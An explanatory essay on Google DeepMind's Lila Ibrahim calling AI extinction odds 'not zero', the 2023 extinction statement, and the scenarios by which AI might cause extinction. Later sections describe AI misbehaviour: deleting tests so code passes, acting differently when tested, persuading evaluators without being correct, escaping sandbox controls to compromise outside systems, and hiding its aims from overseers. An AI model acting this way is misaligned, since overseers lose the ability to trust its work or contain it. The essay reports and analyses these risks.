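# Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind on the odds of human extinction from AI: "not zero"

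## Who Lila Ibrahim is and what she told Fortune

Lila Ibrahim, the chief AI readiness officer of Google DeepMind, told the business magazine Fortune that the odds of AI causing human extinction are "not zero" and that anything more exact would be guessing. Fortune published the interview on 6 August 2026. Google DeepMind is the main AI laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It develops Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot app and the AI answers in its search engine.

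Ibrahim had expressed a similar worry before, when she signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run two of Google DeepMind's main competitors, signed it too. So by 2026 it was no longer strange for a senior person at an AI company to suggest in public that the technology might one day kill everybody. In her interview with Fortune, Ibrahim also said how likely she thinks this is, describing the odds as "not zero".

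### From Intel to DeepMind

Ibrahim is an engineer by training, and she gives that as her reason for not putting a number on the odds of extinction. Her father, an electrical engineer who had come to the United States from Lebanon, used to draw microchip designs at home in coloured pencil, some of them for heart pacemakers. In *How Google DeepMind is building AI that can help humanity*, an episode of the business podcast Masters of Scale, she traces her choice of career to those drawings.

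She took a degree in electrical engineering at Purdue University in Indiana and joined the chipmaker Intel in 1993. There she designed microprocessors and programmed in assembler, a language one step above machine code, according to DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2018) in *Our first COO Lila Ibrahim takes DeepMind to the next level*. She later served as chief of staff to Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, and led the company's emerging markets group. In 2010 she left for Kleiner Perkins, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, where she was chief of staff to the investor John Doerr. She then became chief operating officer of Coursera, which offers online courses.

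DeepMind hired her in 2018 as its first chief operating officer. Fortune's Orianna Rosa Royle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind’s chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana* that she spent more than 50 hours in interviews for the job and had no formal background in AI or research. Her responsibilities included operations, policy, communications, personnel, governance and ethics, according to the World Economic Forum's *Lila Ibrahim*. For almost eight years she ran much of the organisation around the researchers, which gave her a close view of what the laboratory was building and how its leaders talked about risk. She is not a forecaster, however, and doesn't present herself as one.

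### What a chief AI readiness officer does

In January 2026, Ibrahim became the first person at the company to hold her present post. *Lila Ibrahim*, her official biography at Team4Tech, an education charity she co-founded, describes the job as helping to prepare the world for more powerful AI, through teams that work with industry, schools, governments and civil society.

A more concrete account appeared three weeks after the Fortune interview, in TIME's *Lila Ibrahim* (2026), part of the magazine's list of influential people in AI. On this account she tries to anticipate what future systems will be able to do, and makes sure that her teams have studied the implications. When a capability arrives, her teams should be ready to test it and to help set policies for it. The work extends beyond Google to the AI safety institutes that several governments run, and to outside scientists and economists.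 "We're never going to have as much time to prepare as now," she told the magazine, because of the speed at which the technology is developing. She also expects that every AI company will have an officer like her some day. (TIME discloses that it has a technology partnership with Google.)

According to Stackforce's *Lila Ibrahim*, apparently a copy of her LinkedIn profile, she leads the Responsibility team, a Frontier AI Global Affairs team, an "Impact Accelerator" and a unit for strategic initiatives and public engagement. Those names suggest that a good part of her job is policy and outreach, which arguably includes talking to Fortune about extinction.

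### The interview

Fortune published the interview as an article with about ten quotations from Ibrahim. The rest of Royle (2026), *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out...*, is paraphrase and material about other people. Royle prints neither a transcript nor the exact question that Ibrahim answered with "It's not zero", so readers have to infer what "it" means. Royle introduces the quotation with the 2023 statement and the risk of human extinction from AI. That risk is the natural reading, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. But the phrase "doomsday scenario" and the idea that Ibrahim was "revealing" something are Royle's. The headline describes her answer as a warning, though her words read more like a short reply to a direct question.

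Ibrahim briefly explained why she stopped at "not zero." "Anything beyond that is just me guessing," she said, and then, after an ellipsis in the printed text, "That's the engineer in me." The ellipsis could mark a pause or replace several sentences of explanation. The printed quote suggests she thinks an engineer shouldn't state a figure she can't back up.

Many people in AI do give a number, which they call p(doom). It is a person's subjective estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. "Existential catastrophe" covers human extinction and also any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects that people survive, such as permanently losing any say over their own future. Nobody has a standard method for working out a p(doom), according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI. There are no past cases to count, so each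 person relies on theoretical arguments and their own judgement of matters such as how fast AI will develop and how well governments will handle it. People also differ over what they include in "doom".

Given all that, Ibrahim's refusal is easy to understand, but it is still a choice. Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, face the same lack of data and give numbers anyway. Royle cites their figures right after Ibrahim's answer, but does not say whether she asked Ibrahim about them or what Ibrahim thinks of them.

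Three years after signing the 2023 statement, Ibrahim still held that it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk". Existential risk covers more than extinction, but people often use the two terms interchangeably, so it is hard to say whether she meant the wider one. It is also unclear whether "us" means Google DeepMind or the whole industry. Either way, her claim about conduct doesn't depend on any particular probability, since someone could think the risk very small and still hold that the companies creating it owe the public an open discussion.

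She then named two questions that keep her up at night. One is whether "we" are doing everything possible to reduce the risks, and the other is whether "we" are doing everything possible to "maximize the opportunity". She said the two "go hand in hand" in her mind. She had made the same two points in June 2023, days after the statement came out, when she answered questions by email for TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023). Her examples of risk then were bias, safety and inequality. Only the reporter mentioned extinction in that article, when describing the statement, so she spoke more plainly in 2026, at least about extinction.

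Royle prints no argument for why the two worries should go together, but Ibrahim gave one to TIME later that month. She said that if AI is to do good in the world, the companies building it have to take extra steps to reduce the risks and keep the public's trust. On that view, safety work is necessary to get the benefits at all. The argument works well for a hospital that won't buy a system it doesn't trust. It is less helpful when the two aims conflict, for instance when the safer course is to hold back a model that could already be useful. Ibrahim doesn't address that case in any of her printed remarks.

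In Royle's paraphrase, Ibrahim called the pandemic a reminder that catastrophic risks aren't always the ones people see coming. She also said that as the internet and then social media grew, businesses talked too little about what could go wrong. "We didn't sit around the table when we were making investment decisions" and discuss the risks properly, she said, adding that people can be too absorbed in "the here and now". She didn't name a firm, but she seems to be recalling her work in venture capital in the early 2010s, when social media companies were growing fast.

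Ibrahim uses the pandemic to show that the next disaster may be one nobody anticipated. Her comparison with social media better supports her point about irresponsible silence, because investors could have raised the risks and mostly didn't. Neither comparison helps estimate how likely extinction is, and she doesn't claim that it does.

Royle also reports that Ibrahim would like people to treat apocalyptic science fiction films as cautionary tales. She said that if "we" do nothing to mitigate "that", and put no money or effort into the benefits either, the result is "exactly where we don't want to go". Out of context, "that" could refer to the futures in the films or to risk in general. The "if" matters because it makes the bad outcome depend on what people do in the meantime. "There's a lot of things that could go wrong," she added.

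In the last part of the article, Royle turns to optimistic predictions. Elon Musk forecasts that money won't matter by 2036, and Altman and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos make predictions about life and work in space. Ibrahim's printed reply doesn't mention any of the three men. "I don't think we can really predict what a future state looks like," she said. Royle goes further in a paraphrase, writing that Ibrahim said the technology is moving too fast for anyone to know with real accuracy what comes next.

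Ibrahim would rather discuss how AI could be used. Royle writes that Ibrahim has in mind problems such as extreme weather and industrial waste, and wants the benefits to reach more people than the handful who run the AI companies. Ibrahim herself asked for debates about which diseases "we" could solve with a tool that finds patterns humans have missed. She said that much of her thinking concerns "how we get to a future versus what the future is". She declined to put a number on the worst outcome or to describe the best one, and gave much the same reason both times, that nobody knows enough.

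### The leadership change of 5 August

The day before the interview appeared, Google announced that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, explained the changes to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), which includes a note from Hassabis. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its daily running. Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (2026) noted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that he did so as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, without the title of chief executive. On the same day, Google confirmed that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, was leaving to start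 a company with three colleagues, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reported that Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late at the time, that several leading researchers had left for competitors, and that some employees had resigned in protest at a deal with the Pentagon. Google did not attribute the reshuffle to the delays. Ibrahim kept her post, and neither memo mentions her. Royle doesn't bring up the reshuffle in the interview, and there is no sign that the two were connected.

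Hassabis told staff he was making the move because he had worked towards AGI all his life and now felt it was "close at hand". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (2026) defined it in much the same way, but some researchers set the bar a good deal higher. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, used the term for systems that do scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. How close AGI is depends partly on which definition a speaker has in mind.

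Field's version already goes some way towards superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly every intellectual task. AI could do serious harm without being superintelligent, but many arguments about extinction concern machines of roughly this kind, because people might be unable to outwit or stop them.

Whether such machines would be dangerous depends a great deal on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In a small failure of alignment, a programmer might tell an AI system to get a piece of software to pass its tests, and the system might delete the tests. It would have followed the instruction literally but defeated its purpose, which a person would have understood. Researchers worry about the same kind of failure in systems too capable for anyone to correct. Although alignment is central to the debate about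 extinction, a third of the experts in Field's survey said that they had never heard of the alignment problem, or had heard of it but knew nothing more.

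## The 2023 statement and what signing it commits a person to

The statement Ibrahim signed is a single 22-word sentence. According to it, "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" ought to be "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, with pandemics and nuclear war as the examples. The Center for AI Safety's official page, *Statement on AI Risk*, has the text and a list of prominent signatories.

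Royle uses this sentence to frame Ibrahim's "not zero". Signing it commits a person to more than "not zero", but to less than much of the press coverage suggested.

### The wording

"Mitigating" a danger usually means making it less severe or less likely. Extinction has no milder form, so here the word can only mean making it less likely. A signatory has to think that people can reduce the risk, but not that anyone can remove it completely.

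The phrase "the risk of extinction" presupposes that there is such a risk but doesn't specify its size, which could be one in a million or one in five. Readers took "extinction" to mean the death of every human being. That is narrower than existential catastrophe, which also includes some catastrophes that people survive. A person who mainly fears catastrophes of that kind would be signing a statement that doesn't mention them.

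Saying that reducing the risk should be "a global priority" is a stronger claim than saying the odds are "not zero". Someone who put the odds at one in a trillion could truthfully call them "not zero", but it would be odd for that person to want the whole world to prioritize reducing them. By signing, Ibrahim therefore went further than her answer to Fortune and accepted that the risk is big enough, given what is at stake, to deserve worldwide attention. The phrase doesn't specify how big that is, assign a duty to anyone in particular, or rule out other priorities.

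The education researcher Stephen Downes (2023), in *Statement on AI Risk*, found the claim close to trivial, because reducing the risk of extinction from anything should be a priority. (He also complained that climate change was missing.) Hardly anyone would dispute the general principle, but applying it to AI requires accepting that AI could cause extinction, and many people in 2023 thought the technology far too immature for that.

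Royle's paraphrase says the signatories want the world to treat the risk "as seriously as nuclear war". Taken literally, the statement makes a weaker claim, that the risk should be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. A health ministry can list measles alongside cancer as a priority without spending the same on both. Governments also don't take pandemics and nuclear war equally seriously, so it is hard to know what treating AI as seriously as both would mean. Still, the drafters compared AI to very grave risks, presumably on purpose, and a reader who thinks they meant it was roughly as serious isn't badly wrong.

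The organisers went further than the sentence. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) puts the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and in the release the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for "the same level of effort" that the world had put into reducing nuclear risks. Ibrahim and the others signed the sentence, and nothing on the official page commits them to the press release.

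At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, read the sentence much more weakly. He was surprised by headlines about experts warning of extinction. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He thought he had signed a statement that AI was a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but no cause for panic. That is a strange reading of a sentence with "extinction" in it, but it shows that a signature is imperfect evidence of what a person believes.

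### What the sentence leaves out

The statement gives no probability or date, so people could sign it whether they expect the danger within five years or in two centuries. It also gives no mechanism. "From AI" could cover terrorists who use AI to design a virus, or loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can correct or stop them. Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"...* objected to this vagueness in the warnings of 2023, arguing that without a specific pathway to extinction, people are left with "a generic sense of alarm" and nothing they can act on.

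The sentence Ibrahim signed calls for no specific policy, and this omission matters most for judging her. Two months earlier, Elon Musk and more than a thousand others had signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on developing the next generation of AI systems, as Meyer (2023) recalled in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. A statement of October 2025, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Anyone who signed either of these texts and carried on with the work it names would plainly be breaking their word.

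### How it came about and who signed

The statement was deliberately vague. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had the idea of using a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree on it. According to Kevin Roose (2023), in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Hendrycks similarly wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and remedies, and said a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under *Statement on AI Extinction* recalled that cautious wording had brought more high-profile names to an earlier petition.

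The Center for AI Safety wrote that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Its fairly modest aims were to "open up discussion" and to create "common knowledge" that many experts shared these concerns. A researcher who had worried privately would learn that hundreds of colleagues worried too, and could assume that they all knew this about one another. Hendrycks described the statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had spoken of their fears only in private.

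Organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, among them Hinton, who had just left Google. It then reached the major laboratories, where some employees signed it. The Center for AI Safety verified signatures by email or through personal contact. Roose counted more than 350 signatories working in AI by the day of publication. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons also signed. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China and Russia.

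The press release pointed out that no leader of Meta signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted the absence of Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A missing name is hard to interpret, since the person may have disagreed, disliked the wording or never seen the request.

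### Ibrahim's signature and her other remarks on risk

Ibrahim is on the official list as "COO, Google DeepMind", her job at the time, under "Other Notable Figures" rather than "AI Scientists". Hassabis, then her chief executive, also signed, as did DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and two of its best-known researchers. She was publicly agreeing with the people she worked for, so signing was probably fairly safe.

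She was already interested in AI risk before she signed the statement. In 2019 Purdue Engineering advertised a talk in which she would explain why people from different disciplines have to work together to mitigate the risks of AI. She usually used "risk" in a broader sense that included more ordinary harms than extinction. At a Fortune conference in October 2023, five months after signing, she named three major risks: misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and "long-term risks" (Botros, 2023, *AI is top of mind for leaders*). She wanted companies to tackle them together through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, where leading AI developers work out best practices and meet government officials.

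Ibrahim seemed a little tired of the subject that autumn. In a panel discussion filmed by Fortune, she said that every conversation she'd had about AI that year had been about risk and responsibility. She called those conversations "very, very important" but wished somebody would ask her about the opportunities. That wish is a little at odds with the statement's purpose, which was to get people talking about the worst risks, although she never suggested that they should stop.

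She gave her clearest description of the long-term risks on Masters of Scale in July 2025, when asked how she thought about mitigating risk. She described a continuum with bias and misinformation at the near end, then misuse, and at the far end questions of "who's in control" and whose values the technology is aligned to. Those last questions are close to what researchers mean by loss of control, and of all her views they connect best with the sentence she signed. She doesn't seem to have used the word "extinction" in any of these conversations.

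### The charge of inconsistency

If AI might kill everybody, why help to build it? The South African technology site htxt raised the issue when the statement came out, remarking that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had signed but had not said they would stop developing their models. (Other critics called such warnings marketing or a distraction, which is a separate charge.) Applied to Ibrahim, and with every step written out, the argument goes like this:

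1. She signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
2. She helps run a company that builds the technology in question.
3. Anyone who believed the statement and acted rightly would not help to build that technology.
4. Therefore she either does not believe the statement or is acting wrongly.

The first premise is true, but the argument also needs Ibrahim to have believed the statement, and Schneier's case shows that a person can sign it without believing it. Three years later, she told Fortune that the odds of human extinction from AI were "not zero" and that silence about existential risk would be irresponsible, so it is hard to claim that she signed without believing there was any risk. It is less certain that she thinks the risk is large enough to be a global priority, because she won't say how large it is.

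The second premise is well supported. According to TNW, Google DeepMind's ultimate mission in 2023 was to create AGI. Business Insider's *Lila Ibrahim helps run Google's AI 'engine room'* (2024) described her as helping to guide that pursuit, and "engine room" was her own phrase. She has also counted herself among the "builders". The premise is a little weaker in 2026 than when she signed, because her present job is more about preparing for AI than producing it, but she is still a senior executive at the company.

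Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. It doesn't follow from the statement, which proposes no policy. It depends on the further claim that Google DeepMind makes extinction more likely by building AI. A defender can deny this by arguing that if several companies and countries are going to build powerful AI anyway, a careful developer might lower the total risk by replacing a careless one or by finding safety methods that the rest can copy.

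To illustrate the reply with invented numbers, suppose the chance of extinction would be 6 percent if Google DeepMind closed and its competitors carried on, and 5 percent if it stayed open. Staying open would then reduce the risk by one percentage point, even if the company's own systems accounted for part of the remaining 5 percent. On those figures, Ibrahim could believe the whole statement and still work there with a clear conscience, as far as this argument is concerned.

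But a strong extra competitor may also make everyone else hurry. If the others respond by cutting their safety testing, the figure with Google DeepMind in the race could be 7 percent instead of 5. The worry is plausible. Hassabis himself spoke of a possible "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories at an event reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), and described the competitive environment as the most ferocious in history. The reply is also very convenient. OpenAI and Anthropic can each make it too, and the race gets bigger if every company joins because it trusts itself more than the others.

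A second defence works even if the race is harmful. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter compared AI development to overfishing, where everyone would gain from restraint but each fisherman does better by continuing to fish. A fisherman can sincerely call for catch limits and keep fishing until they arrive, because stopping alone would save few fish. Similarly, an AI executive could want a slowdown that binds everyone and still see no point in stopping alone. The word "global" in the statement fits this view quite well.

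But the analogy is weaker for a company of Google DeepMind's size. Only a handful of companies can build the most advanced AI, so the others would notice if one withdrew, whereas one fishing boat among thousands hardly matters. The same newsletter includes another comparison, from the researcher Katja Grace, of a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may fall through too, so even a selfish person has reason to go slowly. The fisherman is also convincing only if he campaigns for limits. Hassabis called for "smart regulation" at Stanford, and Ibrahim has asked for cooperation between companies, but neither is a call for a binding slowdown.

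Ibrahim has made neither defence in her published remarks, which are more personal. CNN's *Why the COO of one of the world's foremost AI companies spent...* (2024) presents her long interviews as a time when she weighed the risks and benefits of working on AI. The doubts she described to Masters of Scale were more practical. She had no background in AI, and the job was in London while she lived in Silicon Valley. She did say that taking the job felt like a "moral calling", and that she hoped to help make sure AI happens with communities and not to them.

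That suggests a version of the careful-developer argument about one person instead of a whole company. Even if Google DeepMind makes the world more dangerous, an executive who oversees its safety work might make it less dangerous than her replacement would. The argument is stronger for Ibrahim than for Hassabis, who had far more say over whether the company raced at all. Ibrahim's co-signatory Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, was franker on the panel filmed by Fortune when an audience member asked how the speakers lived with what they were inventing. Her answer explains how someone might cope with the job, but it doesn't justify doing it. She spoke of a "duality" of benefit and risk and said there was no perfect answer, but that no company should have to decide these things alone, and maybe that made it feel a little less "personally on you".

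The careful-developer reply also depends on how careful the company is. Ibrahim told Masters of Scale that an interdisciplinary group reviews all of Google DeepMind's models and asks what might go wrong. She conceded that problems would still occur, and said the company would then need to respond and learn quickly. That approach is sensible for a biased chatbot, but precautions against extinction have to work beforehand, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. She said the company does an "incredible amount" of research on each kind of risk, including the long-term ones, but doesn't talk publicly about much of it. Outsiders therefore have to take much of this defence on trust.

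## How AI could cause human extinction, and how hard that would be

Neither the 2023 statement nor the printed interview with Ibrahim describes how AI might kill everyone. Others have tried to work out how it could happen, but many of them write about several disasters at once, so it helps to separate extinction from the rest before looking at their arguments.

### Four outcomes that people call "doom"

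Some people who talk about "doom" mean that literally everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). At least four outcomes are worth keeping apart:

- Extinction, with no survivors at all.
- The collapse of civilisation, in which people survive without working states, power grids or long-distance trade.
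- Permanent loss of control, in which people survive but never get control of AI back.
- A very bad future of some other kind, such as a dictatorship that uses obedient AI to make itself impossible to overthrow.

A catastrophe that left 10,000 people alive would kill all but about one in every 800,000 people. Humanity would not yet be extinct, and whether it survived would depend on where those people were. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. That seems plausible for 10,000 people in one fertile valley. If they were scattered across the world in 500 groups of 20, most of the groups might die out within a few generations. If all of them did, the catastrophe would have slowly caused extinction.

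If the 10,000 survivors instead rebuild, and after several thousand years their descendants live as well as people do now, the event isn't an existential catastrophe on the strict definition either, because the loss wasn't permanent. More than eight billion people would still have died, so it is not very reassuring to hear that an event would fall short of extinction.

The line between losing control and a very bad future is less clear. In the dictatorship above, somebody is in control, but not somebody most people would choose. In the opposite case, AI systems run everything and nobody can overrule them, but people are healthy and comfortable. Some would call that a catastrophe, and others might not mind much. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction, and could mean anything from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation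 of humanity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports finding no common, clear definition of loss of control in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries, although California and the European Union both already expect AI developers to deal with the risk.

Ibrahim's "not zero" seems to refer only to extinction, the narrowest of these outcomes. Someone could easily think that loss of control is fairly likely but extinction is very unlikely.

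### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Humans are difficult to wipe out because they live in almost every environment on Earth and can learn about a threat and respond to it. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of what could kill everyone. Epidemics that European colonists carried to the Americas killed an estimated 90 percent of the indigenous population, but some people survived. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that extinction "remains a very high bar", even for several disasters combined.

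In 2025 RAND, best known for its work on nuclear strategy during the cold war, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer led the team, which included an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", and they tested it by trying to describe one. They counted only the death of everyone as extinction. They asked whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, and left aside whether it would ever try.

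They examined three means, starting with nuclear weapons. Vermeer expects some people would survive even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. There are too few to irradiate all the usable farmland, and detonating them where there is most fuel to burn would still produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The team also considered how AI might bring about a nuclear war, for instance by deceiving the people with authority to launch. The study found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. A nuclear war could still kill most of humanity. Xia and colleagues, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, estimate that more than five billion people could die in a war between Russia and the United States, though other modellers expect less smoke and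 a milder effect.

The team was less sure about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but Vermeer thinks engineered pathogens could probably be deadlier. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI system would have to find and kill the people the disease had missed. The researchers could not rule out this extinction risk or determine whether it was likely.

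The third means was malicious geoengineering, in this case deliberately overheating the planet. Vermeer doesn't think ordinary climate change could cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But some greenhouse gases are much more powerful than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The researchers called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it, so people might be able to carry out the scenario that came closest to refuting their hypothesis without AI.

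On RAND's account, an AI system would need all of the following to succeed:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch weapons;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that some help and the rest don't notice in time;
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it have died.

The last condition is easy to overlook, but data centres need electricity, repairs and spare parts, so a system that killed its maintainers too early would shut down before it had killed everyone. Vermeer still thinks somebody could plausibly create AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without intending to. On whether AI will one day kill everyone, he says it is "not absurd to say it could".

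RAND's study is good evidence that extinction would be difficult, at least by these means, but weaker evidence that AI could not cause it. The hypothesis includes the word "conclusively", so a scenario that is merely possible does not refute it, and the pathogen scenario did remain possible. The researchers also accepted that a capable attacker might combine several means, and noted that even a viable group of survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

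The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to three means chosen by much less intelligent people. A commenter under the post replied that the critics should then name another one. Nobody can list what a superintelligence might invent, so a survey of known means can't prove that people are safe. But nobody can assess a danger that nobody can describe, and critics could appeal to unknown methods to dismiss any reassuring study.

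### People who use AI to kill

In the simplest route to extinction, people use AI to help them kill. A group sets out to kill on an enormous scale, and an AI system gives it expertise it would otherwise need from trained specialists. The group makes a weapon without being caught. That weapon, or a series of weapons, then has to reach every person on Earth.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing the worst harms from AGI, explains why AI could make plots to cause such harm more dangerous. AI could give one user weapons expertise and a large workforce, and help that user evade surveillance. It could also reduce the need for accomplices, who today can refuse to help or go to the police.

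Few people would want to do this. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to weaponise anthrax and carried out nerve agent attacks. But ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that even Aum wanted to spare its own several thousand members. If its plan had worked perfectly, it would have left roughly as many people alive as Vermeer thinks the species needs to survive. Most attackers would have more limited aims. This route therefore leads much more easily to mass death than to extinction, unless the attackers badly misjudge their weapon or other disasters follow.

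The evidence that AI could help such people has become stronger. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that early evidence suggested existing models did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause severe harm. But according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to later models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This does not mean the tests found that the models could provide such help.

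### A superintelligence that nobody can stop

ÓhÉigeartaigh considers loss of control over a very capable AI system the scenario most directly linked to human extinction. It is also a main subject of the International AI Safety Report, a review of AI risk research chaired by Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". They take no side on how likely this is. They write that some experts find outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never be capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour.

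For a severe loss of control, in their view, an AI system needs sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully and an environment that gives it the opportunity. An argument for extinction has to go further. Written out in full, it runs roughly like this:

1. People will build AI systems capable of defeating human attempts to control them.
2. At least one of these systems will be misaligned, and its developers won't find or fix the problem in time.
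3. That system will have, or will be able to get, the access it needs to do enormous harm.
4. Once it acts, people will be unable to stop it.
5. It will then cause the death of every human being, on purpose or as a side effect.

If all five premises are true, AI causes human extinction. Someone who only thinks the risk is above zero just has to accept that all five might be true together.

Sceptics of the first premise could cite the International AI Safety Report. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote there that AI agents reliably failed at longer tasks, and that a severe loss of control would require several abilities working together at a level beyond current systems. But they also reported that the length of task an agent could complete on its own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and their account of early 2026 is already dated. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental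 obstacle that would keep AI at human level. They add that even human-level AI could achieve more than people do if companies ran it at great speed and scale. This doesn't guarantee that the first premise is true, but the limits of current systems are a poor reason to reject it.

Developers already notice and correct many faults while AI systems are still weak, which gives some hope that they will correct misalignment in the same way. But training can go wrong without anyone noticing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, and nobody could have told from its behaviour in training. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing them that an answer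 was correct, but no better at finding correct answers. Tests can miss faults too, because models now regularly identify test prompts as tests and may behave differently in them.

These results support part of the second premise by showing that developers can instil a goal they didn't intend. They don't establish that such a goal would lead a system to act against humanity. An agent that walks to the wrong spot in a game is very different from a system that pursues a harmful goal for years while hiding it.

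People could refuse to connect a powerful AI system to laboratories, power grids or banks, but companies have commercial reasons to be less strict. A system that can act is more useful than one that can only talk, and competition puts pressure on developers to drop safeguards that take time or money. A system might also get access that nobody gave it. In July 2026, during OpenAI's own security tests, its models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised some of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI describes the incident as a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The incident is real evidence for the third premise, though a break-in that people discover and end is still far from a permanent loss of control.

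A common first objection to the fourth premise is that somebody would switch the machine off. RAND's condition about maintainers is a more careful version of this objection, because it means an AI system would depend on people for a long time. The reply is that a capable system could conceal its aims until it no longer needed people. It might not have to kill many of them, either. The Existential Risk Observatory compares this with the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the population, and led a country of nine million to surrender. On this view, RAND used far too strict a test by asking how an AI system could kill everybody at once.

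The comparison shows that conquerors can take control without killing most of the people they conquer. It is less convincing for AI, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their country. An AI system would need an equivalent, whether robots or human followers. But the Netherlands regained its freedom because outside allies defeated Germany, and after a worldwide loss of control there would be no outside allies to help.

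The fifth premise links loss of control to extinction, and people who worry about AI sometimes pass over it quickly. RAND found that extinction was not plausible by the three means it studied "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". A misaligned system that already had control might have no reason to seek it, and people might even be useful to it.

ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the standard reply that an AI system could cause extinction through indifference. It might alter the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes, and people would die much as animals do when somebody builds a road through their habitat. The Existential Risk Observatory adds that a system in permanent control could bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time. This is a good answer to the claim that killing everyone would be too difficult, but it doesn't establish that a system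 in control would do it. Such a system could have the power to remove the atmosphere or to preserve a few million people in comfort, and what it did would depend on goals that nobody can specify in advance.

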